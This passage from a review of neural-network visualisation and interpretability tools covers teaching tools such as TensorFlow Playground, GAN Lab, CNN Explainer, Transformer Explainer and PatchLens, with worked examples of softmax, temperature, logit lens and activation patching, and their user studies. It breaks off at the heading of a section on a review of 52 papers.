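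*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes agents that search for features, propose competing explanations and test them on new prompts. An agent can get its data directly from code, so it has little need for visualisations. If such agents become common, visualisations may serve mainly to let people check the agents' conclusions. The tools' makers have described what they expect agents to do, but have so far published little about how agents use the tools.

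### Shared choices and their cost to newcomers

All these tools put a lot on the screen, because an engineer doesn't know where a fault is and has to compare many neurons or examples to find it. The first version of ActiVis showed only one example at a time, which made comparison impossible. The second showed the activations for every operation in the network, sometimes nearly a hundred, which was too much even for experts. The final version shows the whole architecture but only the activations that the user selects.

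The LSTMVis team tried starting with an overview, the usual advice for designing visualisations, but found that it revealed few interpretable patterns in large data sets, so their tool requires users to start with a hypothesis. A newcomer may not have one and cannot tell which of several hundred lines to ignore.

Susan's case shows the value of linked views. The grid showed a distinct pattern for each type of question, which suggested that the model was doing well, but the scatter plot showed the types overlapping. An experienced user takes this mismatch as a reason to look at individual mistakes, but a beginner has to learn to read both views before noticing it.

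Experts also need to load their own models and data to find the faults in them. Facebook's developers could connect a model to ActiVis with three function calls, but only because the company's engineers had already built ActiVis into their training platform. Users of other tools may have to install software, convert files and find a powerful enough computer. Anthropic's *headvis*, the public code for HeadVis, comes with a warning that it is not maintained.

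The LSTMVis website had about 19,500 page views in its first 300 days, but only 10 per cent of users tried the online demonstration. Most of those used the data sets from the introductory video and did not explore further. The figures don't distinguish experts from beginners, so they don't show which users were put off. Neuronpedia saves users much of the work by running models on its own servers, but most visitors can only use models that someone has already prepared.

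The newer tools make it easy to move between the display and code. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit in which one line of code turns an analysis into an interactive web page, and the diagrams on the interp-engine website provide code that users can copy. Experts need this because a rule they infer from a display can be wrong.

Luger and colleagues found an attention head that links the two parts of a year, such as the "1" and "776" into which their model splits 1776. The examples in HeadVis suggested that the head did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they ran the same sentence with each year in turn, the head responded strongly only up to 1986. Someone who cannot write that test, or get an agent to write it, is likely to believe that the head works for the whole range.

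Finally, expert tools explain very little on the screen, because their users return often and know the vocabulary, and because text takes up space that could show data. Lin cites the "already-packed" display of attribution graphs as a reason for shortening feature labels, one of which went from 23 words to "sounds". A researcher understands that a feature labelled "say 8" makes the token "8" more likely to come next, but a non-expert could mistake the label for an instruction.

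The teaching material for these tools is separate from the tools themselves. Neuronpedia links to a two-part video series called "Attribution Graphs for Dummies", and the interp-engine website has a chatbot that answers questions about the documentation. Luger and colleagues advise researchers to spend a few hours exploring heads in HeadVis, because some intuition "only comes from looking". That is reasonable advice for someone who studies attention for a living, but a beginner might not know what to look for.

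## Reports on tools designed for learners

Designers of teaching tools can choose which model to show, whereas expert tools have to accept whatever model an engineer needs to examine. They usually pick a model that runs in a web browser without installation, and then have to decide which parts of a real network to keep. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from the designers themselves. One research group at Georgia Tech helped to build three of the best-known tools, GAN Lab, CNN Explainer and Transformer Explainer, and also ran the main studies of them.

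### TensorFlow Playground: a tiny network trained live

Hyperparameters are settings of a neural network that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Experts choose them partly by intuition, which they gain by coding and training many networks. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes TensorFlow Playground, a Google web page that gives beginners a quicker way to develop this intuition.

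The network in TensorFlow Playground takes two numbers as input, each between −1 and 1, so every possible input is a point in a square. The learner picks one of four artificial data sets and presses play. The network then trains in the browser on a task such as separating two classes of points.

A small heatmap for each neuron shows its activation at every point in the square. In many trained networks, the first layer's heatmaps have straight boundaries, and later layers combine these into more complicated regions. Expert tools cannot show a neuron's response to every possible input because there are too many possible photographs or sentences.

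Suppose one class forms a disc in the middle of the square and the other forms a ring around it. A single neuron that receives the two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, can only divide the square with a straight line, which will never separate a disc from a ring. The learner can add neurons until their lines enclose the disc, or can switch on two extra inputs, x₁² and x₂². The sum of these is the squared distance from the centre, so one neuron can now separate the classes with a rule such as:

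x₁² + x₂² < 0.25

This describes a circle of radius 0.5. Smilkov and colleagues included the extra inputs to show that a simple classifier can solve a problem with a curved boundary if it has suitable features.

Learners can also change the learning rate, the activation function and the amount of noise in the data, and immediately see the effect. They can learn from failures too, as in one example where the learning rate is at its maximum and the network never separates the classes, however long it trains. The page's tagline is "You can't break it. We promise." The web address records the current settings, so teachers can send a class a link to a particular network. They can also hide any controls that the lesson doesn't need.

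By 2018, Hohman and colleagues were calling TensorFlow Playground a "go-to tool" for gaining intuition about how networks learn. Smilkov and colleagues report no user study, but they saw onlookers laugh and gasp as a network failed to separate two interleaved spirals, and Reddit users compete to find settings that worked. This suggests people enjoyed the tool but doesn't show what they learned. Wang and colleagues later objected that the tool leaves out the underlying arithmetic, and that learners may find it hard to apply lessons from artificial points to realistic data.

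### GAN Lab: data with two dimensions

*GAN Lab* (Kahng, Thorat and colleagues, 2018) took a similar approach to a harder subject. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into fake data, such as images, and the discriminator estimates whether an example is real or fake. As each network improves, the other's task changes, which is difficult to show in a static diagram.

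GANs usually work with images, in which every pixel is a separate dimension. A tool that plots images as dots has to project these dimensions onto two, and a learner would have to understand the projection as well as the GAN. Kahng and colleagues avoided this by using data with only two dimensions. Real examples are green dots, fake ones are purple dots, and the background colour shows which areas the discriminator considers real. The learner presses play and watches the purple dots move towards the green ones as the browser trains a real GAN on the artificial data.

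Training takes thousands of rounds, so the tool lets learners advance by one round, update only one of the two networks, or watch each update in slow motion as five labelled steps. In the paper's example, an imaginary beginner called Alice updates only the generator. The fake dots move towards the real ones but overshoot, because they follow the background colour rather than the real dots. When she updates only the discriminator, the dots stay still but the background changes. By alternating between the two, she gets the fake dots to match the real ones. In a normal training run, both networks change in every round, so she could not have separated their effects.

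An early version of GAN Lab had a long list of hyperparameters and no diagram of the model. Pilot users, including machine learning experts, found it difficult because they had to remember which part of the GAN each hyperparameter affected. The team added a diagram and put the hyperparameters next to the relevant parts. A distorted grid that showed how the generator transforms its input also puzzled many users. An animation of a square grid bending into that shape solved the problem without any extra text.

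Learners can also produce a common fault called mode collapse, in which the generator makes nearly the same output every time. But Kahng and colleagues say it is an open question whether the behaviour learners see in two dimensions would occur in the same way with images.

### What people did with GAN Lab

Kahng and Chau (2020), in *How Does Visualization Help People Learn Deep Learning?*, observed six people using GAN Lab. Five were PhD students who had taken a deep learning course, and the sixth was an undergraduate with research experience. After a short introduction to GANs and the tool, the participants explored GAN Lab freely and described their thoughts aloud. On a seven-point scale, they gave it an average of 6.5 for helping them understand what a GAN consists of and 5.5 for helping them understand what the generator does, the lowest of 12 ratings. Participants who knew more about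 GANs used the tool to check what they had read, and one wanted to reproduce mode collapse. Those who knew less needed more guidance, and some weren't sure what to try. Complete beginners would probably need even more guidance.

Kahng and Chau also analysed 20 weeks of activity on the public website in 2019, during which 6,828 people made 124,293 clicks. They focused on the 1,239 people who clicked at least 25 times.

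| Action | Share of the 1,239 active users |
|---|---|
| Train on another ready-made data set | 88% |
| Read the instructions | 65% |
| Draw a data set and train on it | 56% |
| Adjust hyperparameters during training | 27% |
| Watch training in slow motion | 26% |
| Train one network while freezing the other | 22% |

Most active users changed the data, but only about one in five tried Alice's experiment, which comes closest to explaining how a GAN works. Kahng and Chau suggest that data may be more familiar to beginners than hyperparameters. They recommend letting learners supply their own data and offering exercises as well as free exploration. They also recommend fast training, because some visitors left while a large network was still training.

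The logs record what people clicked but not what they learned, which Kahng and Chau say is hard to measure. In earlier studies of algorithm animations, researchers could ask students what a data structure would look like after the next step. Such questions may not suit models that are complex and partly random, so Kahng and Chau suggest also testing whether learners can build a working model.

### CNN Explainer: a working image classifier

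Before designing CNN Explainer, Wang and colleagues interviewed four instructors, who taught convolution with simple drawings and toy examples. The instructors said they would welcome a tool like TensorFlow Playground that worked on real images. The researchers used these interviews to write a survey of 19 people who had studied CNNs, ten of them PhD students.

Many respondents said that the calculations inside the layers were the hardest thing to learn. Fewer chose the network's overall structure, but most wanted a teaching tool to show it. The interviews and survey also showed that connecting the two was difficult. A student may be able to multiply a kernel by a patch of an image, and may know the order of the layers, without understanding how the multiplications turn a photograph into a label. Existing tools mostly explained either the structure or the arithmetic.

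CNN Explainer connects a network's overall structure to its individual calculations through progressive disclosure, revealing detail only on request. Its overview displays the output of every neuron as a small heatmap. When the learner clicks a neuron in a convolutional layer to see the sliding kernel, the distant layers fade while the neighbouring ones stay visible. The learner therefore sees where a calculation belongs in the network before opening its formula.

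The small model sorts real photographs into ten classes, including koalas, pizzas and espressos, and labels 70.8 per cent of new photographs correctly. Learners can upload any image and see all the activations change. They cannot train the model, partly because the browser would have to download and process many images.

The tool also explains softmax, the function that turns the network's final scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

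probability of a class = e^(score of that class) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

If three classes score 2, 1 and 0, raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. When the learner hovers over a number in the formula, the tool highlights the corresponding class.

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so the model has to divide them among its ten classes even if the image belongs to none of them. One student uploaded his own photo to the tool, and the model labelled it espresso. He then worked back through the activations to look for the reason.

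### Sixteen students and CNN Explainer

That student was one of 16 whom Wang and colleagues observed over video calls. Seven were PhD students, seven master's students and two undergraduates. Eleven rated their knowledge of CNNs at 2 or below on a scale from 0 to 5. The students received a five-minute overview of CNNs, a three-minute tutorial and a checklist of features to try, so they had more help than someone who finds the website alone. Their average ratings were above 6 out of 7 on every question except whether the tool was easy to understand.

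Animation was the students' favourite feature, and many replayed it, but they said they understood convolution only after reading the notes on the screen or opening the formula. One said convolution was "not easy to understand" from the animation alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that animations mainly help learners check an idea they have already formed, and say that testing this would require a controlled experiment.

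The less experienced students had trouble getting started. One felt overloaded and "didn't know where to click at the beginning". This is a weakness of progressive disclosure, because learners cannot use hidden detail if they do not find it. Several students relied on the article below the visualisation, and one suggested a step-by-step tutorial.

Students also asked why networks use particular operations, which they could not learn from the arithmetic. A max pooling layer keeps only the largest number in each small patch. One student knew how to compute it but not its purpose, and asked why the network does not keep the smallest number instead. Others asked why a network needs the step that sets negative values to zero. Wang and colleagues propose letting learners replace that step with a linear function to see how the predictions change. Experiments are likely to help more with such questions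 than a closer look at the calculation.

Some students devised their own tests. One searched online for difficult images and uploaded a picture of a pizza topped with bell peppers. The model gave bell pepper a probability of 0.71 and ladybird 0.2, and he guessed that a red dot in the picture had caused the ladybird prediction. He could have checked this by editing out the dot and uploading the picture again.

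### Transformer Explainer: following tokens through GPT-2

Language models are harder to visualise than image classifiers. A learner can watch a kernel slide across a photograph, but a transformer turns each token into hundreds of numbers with no obvious meaning. Cho and colleagues therefore designed Transformer Explainer around the path that tokens take through the model. Coloured bands run from the input text on the left to the predicted next token on the right, and their width shows how many numbers represent each token at that stage.

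When the bands reach attention, each splits into a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point to score their relevance, then combines their values in proportion to the scores. Queries are blue and keys are red, so the scores from comparing them are purple. Clicking on attention opens the calculation as a series of grids. The first shows queries compared with keys, the next shows the results scaled and later tokens blocked out, and the last shows the results after softmax. Learners can hover over any cell to see its number.

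The tool runs a complete copy of the smallest GPT-2 model in the browser and accepts any text, but its display leaves out most of the model at any moment. The attention heads of the visible block appear as a stack of cards with only the top one open. Several supporting operations, such as those that keep the numbers in a stable range, appear only as dots and lines with short notes, because instructors warned that the extra mathematics could overwhelm beginners.

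The first version showed only the first block and first head. Three instructors, two of them co-authors of the paper, said the idea of multiple heads stayed abstract when learners could not compare them. The team added buttons for moving between heads and blocks, then asked 145 people to try both the tool and a blog post. Of these, 74 per cent preferred the tool, but some didn't know what to look at first.

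The team responded with a guided tour of 20 short pages. It starts by explaining that the model generates one token at a time, then follows the data through the model. Each page highlights the relevant part of the picture in yellow, and a finger icon shows where to click. Learners can skip pages or ignore the tour, and clicking on a part of the picture opens the page that explains it. The tour addresses the difficulty students had with CNN Explainer and combines guidance with free exploration, as Kahng and Chau had recommended.

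Cho and colleagues report over 490,000 users, which measures use and not learning, but they also tested the final version in a controlled experiment.

### The temperature slider

GPT-2 gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws the next token at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often. Temperature changes the odds of this draw by dividing every score before the softmax step:

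probability of a token = e^(score ÷ temperature) ÷ sum of e^(score ÷ temperature) over all tokens

For three tokens that score 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | Token scoring 2 | Token scoring 1 | Token scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to 1.01.)

Dividing by 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, which doubles the gaps between them. The first token was 2.7 times as likely as the second and is now 7.4 times as likely. The third token's chance falls from about 1 in 11 to 1 in 63.

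People often describe temperature as a "creativity" control. By moving the slider, a learner can see that temperature changes the tokens' probabilities but not their original scores or ranking. In one of the paper's examples, the candidates to continue a sentence include "visualize" and "create". Their probabilities are 73 and 16 per cent at a low temperature, and 22 and 21 per cent at a high one.

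This helps explain why a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. It also shows why a low temperature doesn't make a model more accurate. If the highest-scoring token is wrong, lowering the temperature makes the model output it more often.

Two other controls remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens. If it keeps two of the three in the table at temperature 1, their probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p keeps the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen value. At 0.4 it would keep only the first token, because that token's probability is 0.67. Each chosen token becomes part of the input, so a learner who keeps clicking "Generate" can see how one unlikely choice affects the rest of the text.

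### LLM Visualization: every operation, but a fixed input

The software engineer Brendan Bycroft released LLM Visualization in 2023. It displays a language model as a three-dimensional structure that the viewer can rotate and enlarge, and shows its calculations "down to every add & multiply", in Bycroft's words. Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024) describes the main demonstration, in which a model with about 85,000 parameters sorts six letters alphabetically.

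The model is small enough to show in full, so a patient reader can trace any number in the output back to the input and easily check whether the answer is right. But the reader cannot type a different input to test an idea. Sorting letters also has only one correct answer, so the task does little to explain why a language model needs probabilities or a temperature setting.

Cho and colleagues argue that LLM Visualization may overwhelm beginners because it presents mathematical detail without simpler levels above it. The argument is plausible, but the one study that compared the tool with Transformer Explainer found almost no difference in ease of use. In *NeuroViz*, Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) asked 31 graduate students to rate seven tools on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100. LLM Visualization scored 67.2 and Transformer Explainer 66.9. However, the students already knew how neural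 networks work and spent only five to seven minutes on each tool. Beginners may need simpler levels more than these students did, so the study doesn't settle the question.

### Newer tools that show training

CNN Explainer, Transformer Explainer and LLM Visualization show trained models, so learners don't see where the weights come from. NeuroViz, Sharma and Rawassizadeh's tool, animates the whole training cycle of a small network. Green pulses carry activations forward through the connections, then red pulses carry error information back from the output. Each neuron's weights change after a red pulse reaches it. Learners can compare the weights before and after the change, and hover over a neuron to see its equation. They can use built-in data sets, such as measurements of three iris species, or upload their own tables.

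The animation could mislead someone who takes its timing literally. Training programs normally calculate corrections for all the layers first and then apply them together, but the red pulses seem to change one layer after another.

NeuroViz had the highest usability score of the seven tools (81.0), but its lead over TensorFlow Playground (77.8) was not statistically significant. Twelve students named TensorFlow Playground as the most effective tool, and ten named NeuroViz. The study included no test of learning. One student said that "a newcomer wouldn't necessarily understand what was going on" in NeuroViz without more guidance.

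Another tool from 2026 lets people train a language model in the browser. A forum post, *Show HN* (2026), presents a version of microgpt, a minimal model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It has about 4,000 parameters and learns to generate names, and users can click on its parts for explanations. One commenter found it much easier to follow than LLM Visualization and liked being able to run the training. Nobody appears to have evaluated the tool formally. Like TensorFlow Playground, which trains simple classifiers, it uses a model small enough to train while the learner watches.

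### The costs of simplifying

Cho and colleagues chose GPT-2 because it is well known, runs quickly and has an architecture similar to that of later models. But it dates from 2019 and only continues the text it is given. Today's chatbots are further trained to follow instructions, and many write out long reasoning before they answer. Learners who see only GPT-2 may underestimate what current models can do, or assume that these models are trained only to predict the next token in ordinary text. Some people who tried Transformer Explainer asked for larger models such as GPT-4, which are too big to run in a browser.

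Designers also tend to leave out what is hard to draw, which may not be the least important part. Every transformer block contains a second main stage after attention, called the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Cho and colleagues gave it no interactive feature of its own but named it as a target for future work. Without one, learners may think that attention does nearly all the processing.

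A clear and enjoyable picture can also make people think they understand more than they do. In the studies of GAN Lab, CNN Explainer and NeuroViz, participants reported how well they understood or how much they liked the tool, but did not take a test of their knowledge. A learner who watched only CNN Explainer's sliding kernel might rate the tool highly without being able to say what the network calculates at each position.

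Wang and colleagues suggest that future tools include short quizzes. The temperature slider would suit one well. Before moving it from 1 to 0.5, the learner could predict how the token's probability of 0.24 will change. A learner who has followed the calculation can work out that it will fall by about half, which is impossible if they only think of temperature as creativity.

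## Adapting a research technique for non-experts

PatchLens, a website that Lincroft and colleagues describe in their paper of the same name, lets people with no background in machine learning use logit lens and activation patching, two techniques that researchers apply to large language models. Most browser-based teaching tools run small models and explain how those models are built, whereas PatchLens uses models that researchers study. It runs them on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a remote service for research on models too large for most people's computers. Since the techniques are unchanged, the rest of the design shows how much researchers normally rely on their own training to use them.

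### Logit lens: reading an activation as words

The paper's main examples use Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, each token's activation is a list of 8,192 numbers, which 80 layers adjust in turn, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by combining this list with a list of weights for that token:

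score of a token = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₈₁₉₂w₈₁₉₂

The a's are the numbers in the activation and the w's are the token's weights.

Logit lens applies a model's final step, scoring every token, at earlier layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. At layer 20, for example, a researcher uses that layer's activation to score every token as if no layers remained. Repeating this at each layer produces a series of guesses. In an example from *Week 1*, a page of course material from Northeastern University, the top guess after "Miles Davis plays the" changes from "thing" to "jazz", then to "horn" and finally to "trumpet".

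The technique works because each layer adds to the list of numbers instead of replacing it, so the list tends to stay in a form that the final step can use. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT Neo. That paper introduced the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer. PatchLens uses the uncorrected version because corrections have to be fitted to every model and learners would need an explanation of a step that the model itself does not perform.

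A model can still hold information about a word that is missing from the list. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a passage that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to "say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked first only in the very last layers. The earlier layers must have carried something that let the model copy the word, in a form that logit lens did not pick up.

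A word can appear in logit lens output without the model using it. When some models translate from French to Chinese, logit lens shows English words in the middle layers. Students on the Northeastern course consider whether the model works through English or whether the final step favours English tokens because most of the training text was English. Logit lens cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes the technique as correlational. It reveals information that is recoverable from an activation, but the later layers may ignore that information.

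### Activation patching: the Colosseum example

Activation patching tests whether the later layers use the information. The example in PatchLens needs two prompts and three runs of the model:

1. Run the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and save the activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. Run the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", without changing anything. The model answers "Rome".
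3. Run the target prompt again, but at layer 20 replace the activation at the end of "Colosseum" with the one saved from "Tower" at the same layer. Let the remaining layers run normally. The model now answers "Paris".

The model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, ending with "um". Since tokens cannot draw on later ones, "um" is the first position where the whole name is available. By layer 20, the words after it have already had many layers in which to draw on the name, and the patch does not alter their activations at that layer. The patch can therefore affect the answer only if those words draw on the "um" position again in later layers, and the change to "Paris" shows that they do.

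The result is also convincing because "Paris" is a specific answer. A patch that only disrupted the model might stop it from answering "Rome", but would be unlikely to produce "Paris", the source prompt's answer.

Before making the patch, a learner can use logit lens to read the activation at "Tower". At layer 20, the top word is "France" and "Paris" is third. The patch then shows that the activation as a whole was enough to change the answer, but not that "France" or "Paris" was the part that mattered, because it moves all 8,192 numbers at once, including information that may not appear among the top words. Lincroft and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they say the patch establishes that the output depended on the words the learner read.

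### The researcher's version: a sweep

A researcher would want to know what happens at the other layers and tokens. The prompt has ten tokens and the model has 80 layers, so there are 800 places to patch. With one unpatched run of each prompt, a single pair of landmarks would take 802 runs, and a hundred pairs would take 80,200. Each layer also has 64 attention heads, so patching every head separately at every token would take 51,200 runs per pair.

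Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise researchers to start with large components and then look more closely at the ones that matter. Faster methods can approximate the results. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend measuring more than the top word, and prefer to record the difference between the scores for two possible answers. A patch could close half the gap between the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" and still leave "Rome" in first place, so someone who looked only at the answer would think that nothing had happened.

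Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known sweep, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran 1,000 factual statements through a version of GPT-2 and added random noise to the name of each subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one activation at a time. Restoring the activation at the last token of the name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, so the end of "Colosseum" is a sensible place to try a patch. However, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different ways of disrupting the prompt and measuring the effect can lead to different interpretations.

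A learner cannot conclude from only one patch that the model stores the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 20. Patching layer 15 or 25 might give the same answer, and a different pair of landmarks might need a different layer. The patch also doesn't show whether the model needs that activation to produce "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower prompt. To test that, the learner would have to patch in the opposite direction, from the Colosseum prompt to the Eiffel Tower one.

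The choice of prompts also limits the conclusion. Patching between the Colosseum and another landmark finds activations that distinguish landmarks. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the same prompt would instead find where the model represents the language. Neither comparison reveals the parts of the model that behave the same way on both prompts, even if the answer depends on them.

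### Thirteen philosophy students

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a summer school workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students followed a tutorial on logit lens in a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. They then used the technique to explore a question of their own.

Nine of the ten who finished found signs of something interesting. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, gave the model a series of pairs: "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several intermediate layers, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". It was a good observation, but the student was "not sure how" to draw firm conclusions about the model from it.

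Ten of the 13 said they were "not at all" or only "slightly" familiar with heatmaps, the usual way to present logit lens results. They struggled to connect the rows and columns to the model, and several asked for a more direct view of how each token changes from layer to layer. Many were also confused that the model makes a prediction after every token of the prompt, and discussing this took up much of the session.

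The students found designing experiments harder than writing a single prompt. One who wanted to study rhyme had to revise the first prompt because the model continued it with a common word that didn't rhyme. Another made so many variations that there were too many graphs to read. When asked what a tool should offer, several described a way to test whether the model uses what logit lens reveals, which is the purpose of activation patching.

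Lincroft and colleagues conclude that the barrier was experiment design, not the technique itself. The students' findings partly support this, but their trouble with the heatmap suggests that some did not fully understand what they were looking at. The notebook also required them to read and connect pieces of code, so it is hard to separate difficulty with experiments from difficulty with programming.

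Designers can remove the need to code without redesigning anything else. The Northeastern course uses a Logit Lens Workbench that needs no programming but still presents a heatmap. It works in a course where teachers can explain the heatmap and help students plan follow-up experiments, but someone who finds a website on their own has neither kind of help.

### What PatchLens changes

Lincroft and colleagues identified five problems in adapting the techniques, and designed a response to each.

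Researchers usually report patching results as line plots, which novices cannot connect to the model because the plots do not show where in it the change took place. PatchLens instead shows a prompt as a grid, with a row for each token, a column for each layer and the top word in each cell. Nostalgebraist's original plots also had words in their cells, but PatchLens adds arrows between the cells to show how information moves through the layers. When a learner clicks a cell, a panel lists its highest-ranked words, and the grid highlights the earlier cells that could have influenced it. To patch, the learner drags a cell from the source grid onto the target grid. A third grid then shows the new run, with colours marking the inserted activation and the cells it changed.

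An experiment involves choosing a question and prompts and interpreting the result, as well as running the technique. A suitable prompt has to lead to one predictable token. If the prompt ends where a sentence could end, the model may add only a full stop. If the answer spans several tokens, the learner sees a fragment such as "co". Patching also requires two prompts that differ as little as possible but have different answers. PatchLens therefore starts with guided activities that supply the question, the prompts and an explanation of the result. Later activities leave more of this to the learner. Optional hints become more specific on request, from a suggestion about where to look to a complete experiment that the tool loads.

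When a patch has no effect, a researcher learns something and tries another location. A beginner cannot tell whether the information was elsewhere, the prompts were unsuitable or the website was broken. Even for a researcher, the result is ambiguous. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a failed patch does not prove an activation irrelevant, because the model may have another route to the same answer. PatchLens activities therefore use only prompts checked in advance on the guided path. This protects beginners from early confusion, but it could make the techniques seem more reliable than they are. Learners can enter their own prompts at any step, and are likely to see their first failed patches when they do.

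Researchers know from experience that a patch tests only one location in one pair of prompts, but non-experts can't tell this from the result alone. PatchLens therefore explains what a technique can and cannot show next to the relevant part of the screen, on the principle that people won't connect a result with a warning they read earlier. Lincroft and colleagues acknowledge that the current version only partly does this for single patches.

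Some workshop students doubted that logit lens was relevant to their questions, because the model they were using continued text and did not write full replies. PatchLens offers larger models, including versions trained to follow instructions, but they still lack the memory and web search of a commercial assistant. Welcome slides explain how these models differ from commercial assistants before the learner runs anything. The activities then teach that the model makes a prediction at every position, runs again for each new token and has only its weights and the prompt to work with. One activity illustrates the last point with the prompt "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is", which the model has to continue even though the prompt never names a colour.

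### The pilot and two refused requests

Lincroft and colleagues tested the first complete version with ten philosophy students from a later year of the same summer school. After a short introduction from an instructor, the students spent two hours using PatchLens with a worksheet. Nine completed the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The average was 51.9, well below the benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability, and scores ranged from 32.5 to 75. Nine people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is poor for a group that had an instructor and a worksheet.

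The students' comments were more useful than the score. Students could not navigate the tool without help, so the team built a walkthrough into the website. Several had forgotten the difference between logit lens and activation patching, so the team expanded the tutorial and added links to explanations. Two lost confidence in the tool after typing a space at the end of a prompt, which changed the next token and gave misleading results. PatchLens now corrects such spaces automatically. The revised version still scored below the benchmark in the later comparison with 61 people.

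The team turned down two requests. Two students found the screen crowded, but the designers kept the dense grid because it lets learners see a prediction develop across many layers at once. They did make the final prediction more prominent, since students had overlooked it. Keeping the grid is understandable because logit lens is meant to show how a prediction develops, but even a dense grid cannot fit every layer of a large model on the screen. The Colosseum prompt fills 800 cells in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and only 8 to 12 layers are visible at once. Learners already have to skip or collapse layers, so starting with fewer columns and adding more on request might have been a reasonable compromise. Participants in the larger study also complained about the layout.

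The other request was to patch several places at once, which Lincroft and colleagues refused because it would make the tool conceptually less clear. If a learner replaces three activations instead of one and the answer changes, it is no longer obvious which replacement was responsible.

However, single patches cannot reveal some mechanisms. Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One part of the model copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds only if it receives information about both words. If a researcher replaces both words with random ones, restoring the information about only "Nobel" or only "Peace" does not bring back the answer. A learner who tried each patch separately could wrongly conclude that neither word mattered.

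Researchers face a related problem when they combine single-patch results into an account of a whole mechanism. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out that a component's measured effect might change when an earlier component changes, and that patching one place at a time generally cannot test this. When they altered two connected attention heads together in a well-studied part of GPT-2, the later head's effect changed by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size in the median run. The single-patch results were a good guide in that case, but the researchers had to make both changes to find this out. One patch is probably right for a first lesson. An optional second patch would help learners who have understood the first and want to know what it could not show.

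### The Patchscopes explorable

Google published an earlier attempt to explain a patching technique outside the research community. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) presents Patchscopes in an "explorable", an article with interactive figures. Google Research's short summary of the project, *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Own Thinking?*, describes its readers as "an external audience".

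Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt designed to make the model describe it. In one case study, the researchers took the activation at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" from each layer of a 40-layer model. They put each activation in place of the "x" at the end of a prompt that listed several names with short descriptions, and the model continued with a description of whatever the activation seemed to represent. Across the article's examples, the model typically identified the person, place or other subject within the first 20 layers.

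The other case studies use the technique to extract facts, such as the largest city in Spain, and to correct mistakes. For example, a model may correctly identify Japan as the origin of sushi and Tokyo as Japan's largest city, but fail to answer a question that requires both facts. Moving an activation from the end of the question to an earlier token sometimes corrects the answer.

Readers can choose among prepared examples and layers but cannot enter their own prompts. They can, however, see the results of many patches. For questions like the one about sushi, a grid shows which combinations of source and target layers give the right answer, and readers can open any of them. This lets them see that a patch works in some layers and not in others, which a single patch in PatchLens would not show.

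The explorable is less suitable for complete beginners than its format suggests. It refers readers who need the basics of transformers to an appendix, and uses terms such as "few-shot" and "hidden representation" in the main text. Hussein and colleagues report no test with readers. The descriptions can also be unreliable, because the model can make false statements even about a subject it has identified correctly. Barez and colleagues add that placing an activation in an unfamiliar prompt can distort or lose some of its information. Readers cannot tell from a fluent description whether this has happened.

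PatchLens lets learners test their own prompts, and the explorable lets them compare many patches, but neither lets them do both. A small sweep might be a practical compromise. Patching only the last token of "Colosseum" at each of the 80 layers would take 82 runs, including the two unpatched ones. The tool could print the 80 answers in a row, so a learner could see where "Paris" changes to "Rome" without reading a plot.

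## Reviews and observations of how experts use the tools

According to their designers, LSTMVis, CNNVis and ActiVis were each useful to skilled people. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) asked how much such accounts can establish. They compared designers' claims with the evidence for them in 52 papers on visualisation for machine learning, including the papers on these three tools.

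### A review of 52 papers

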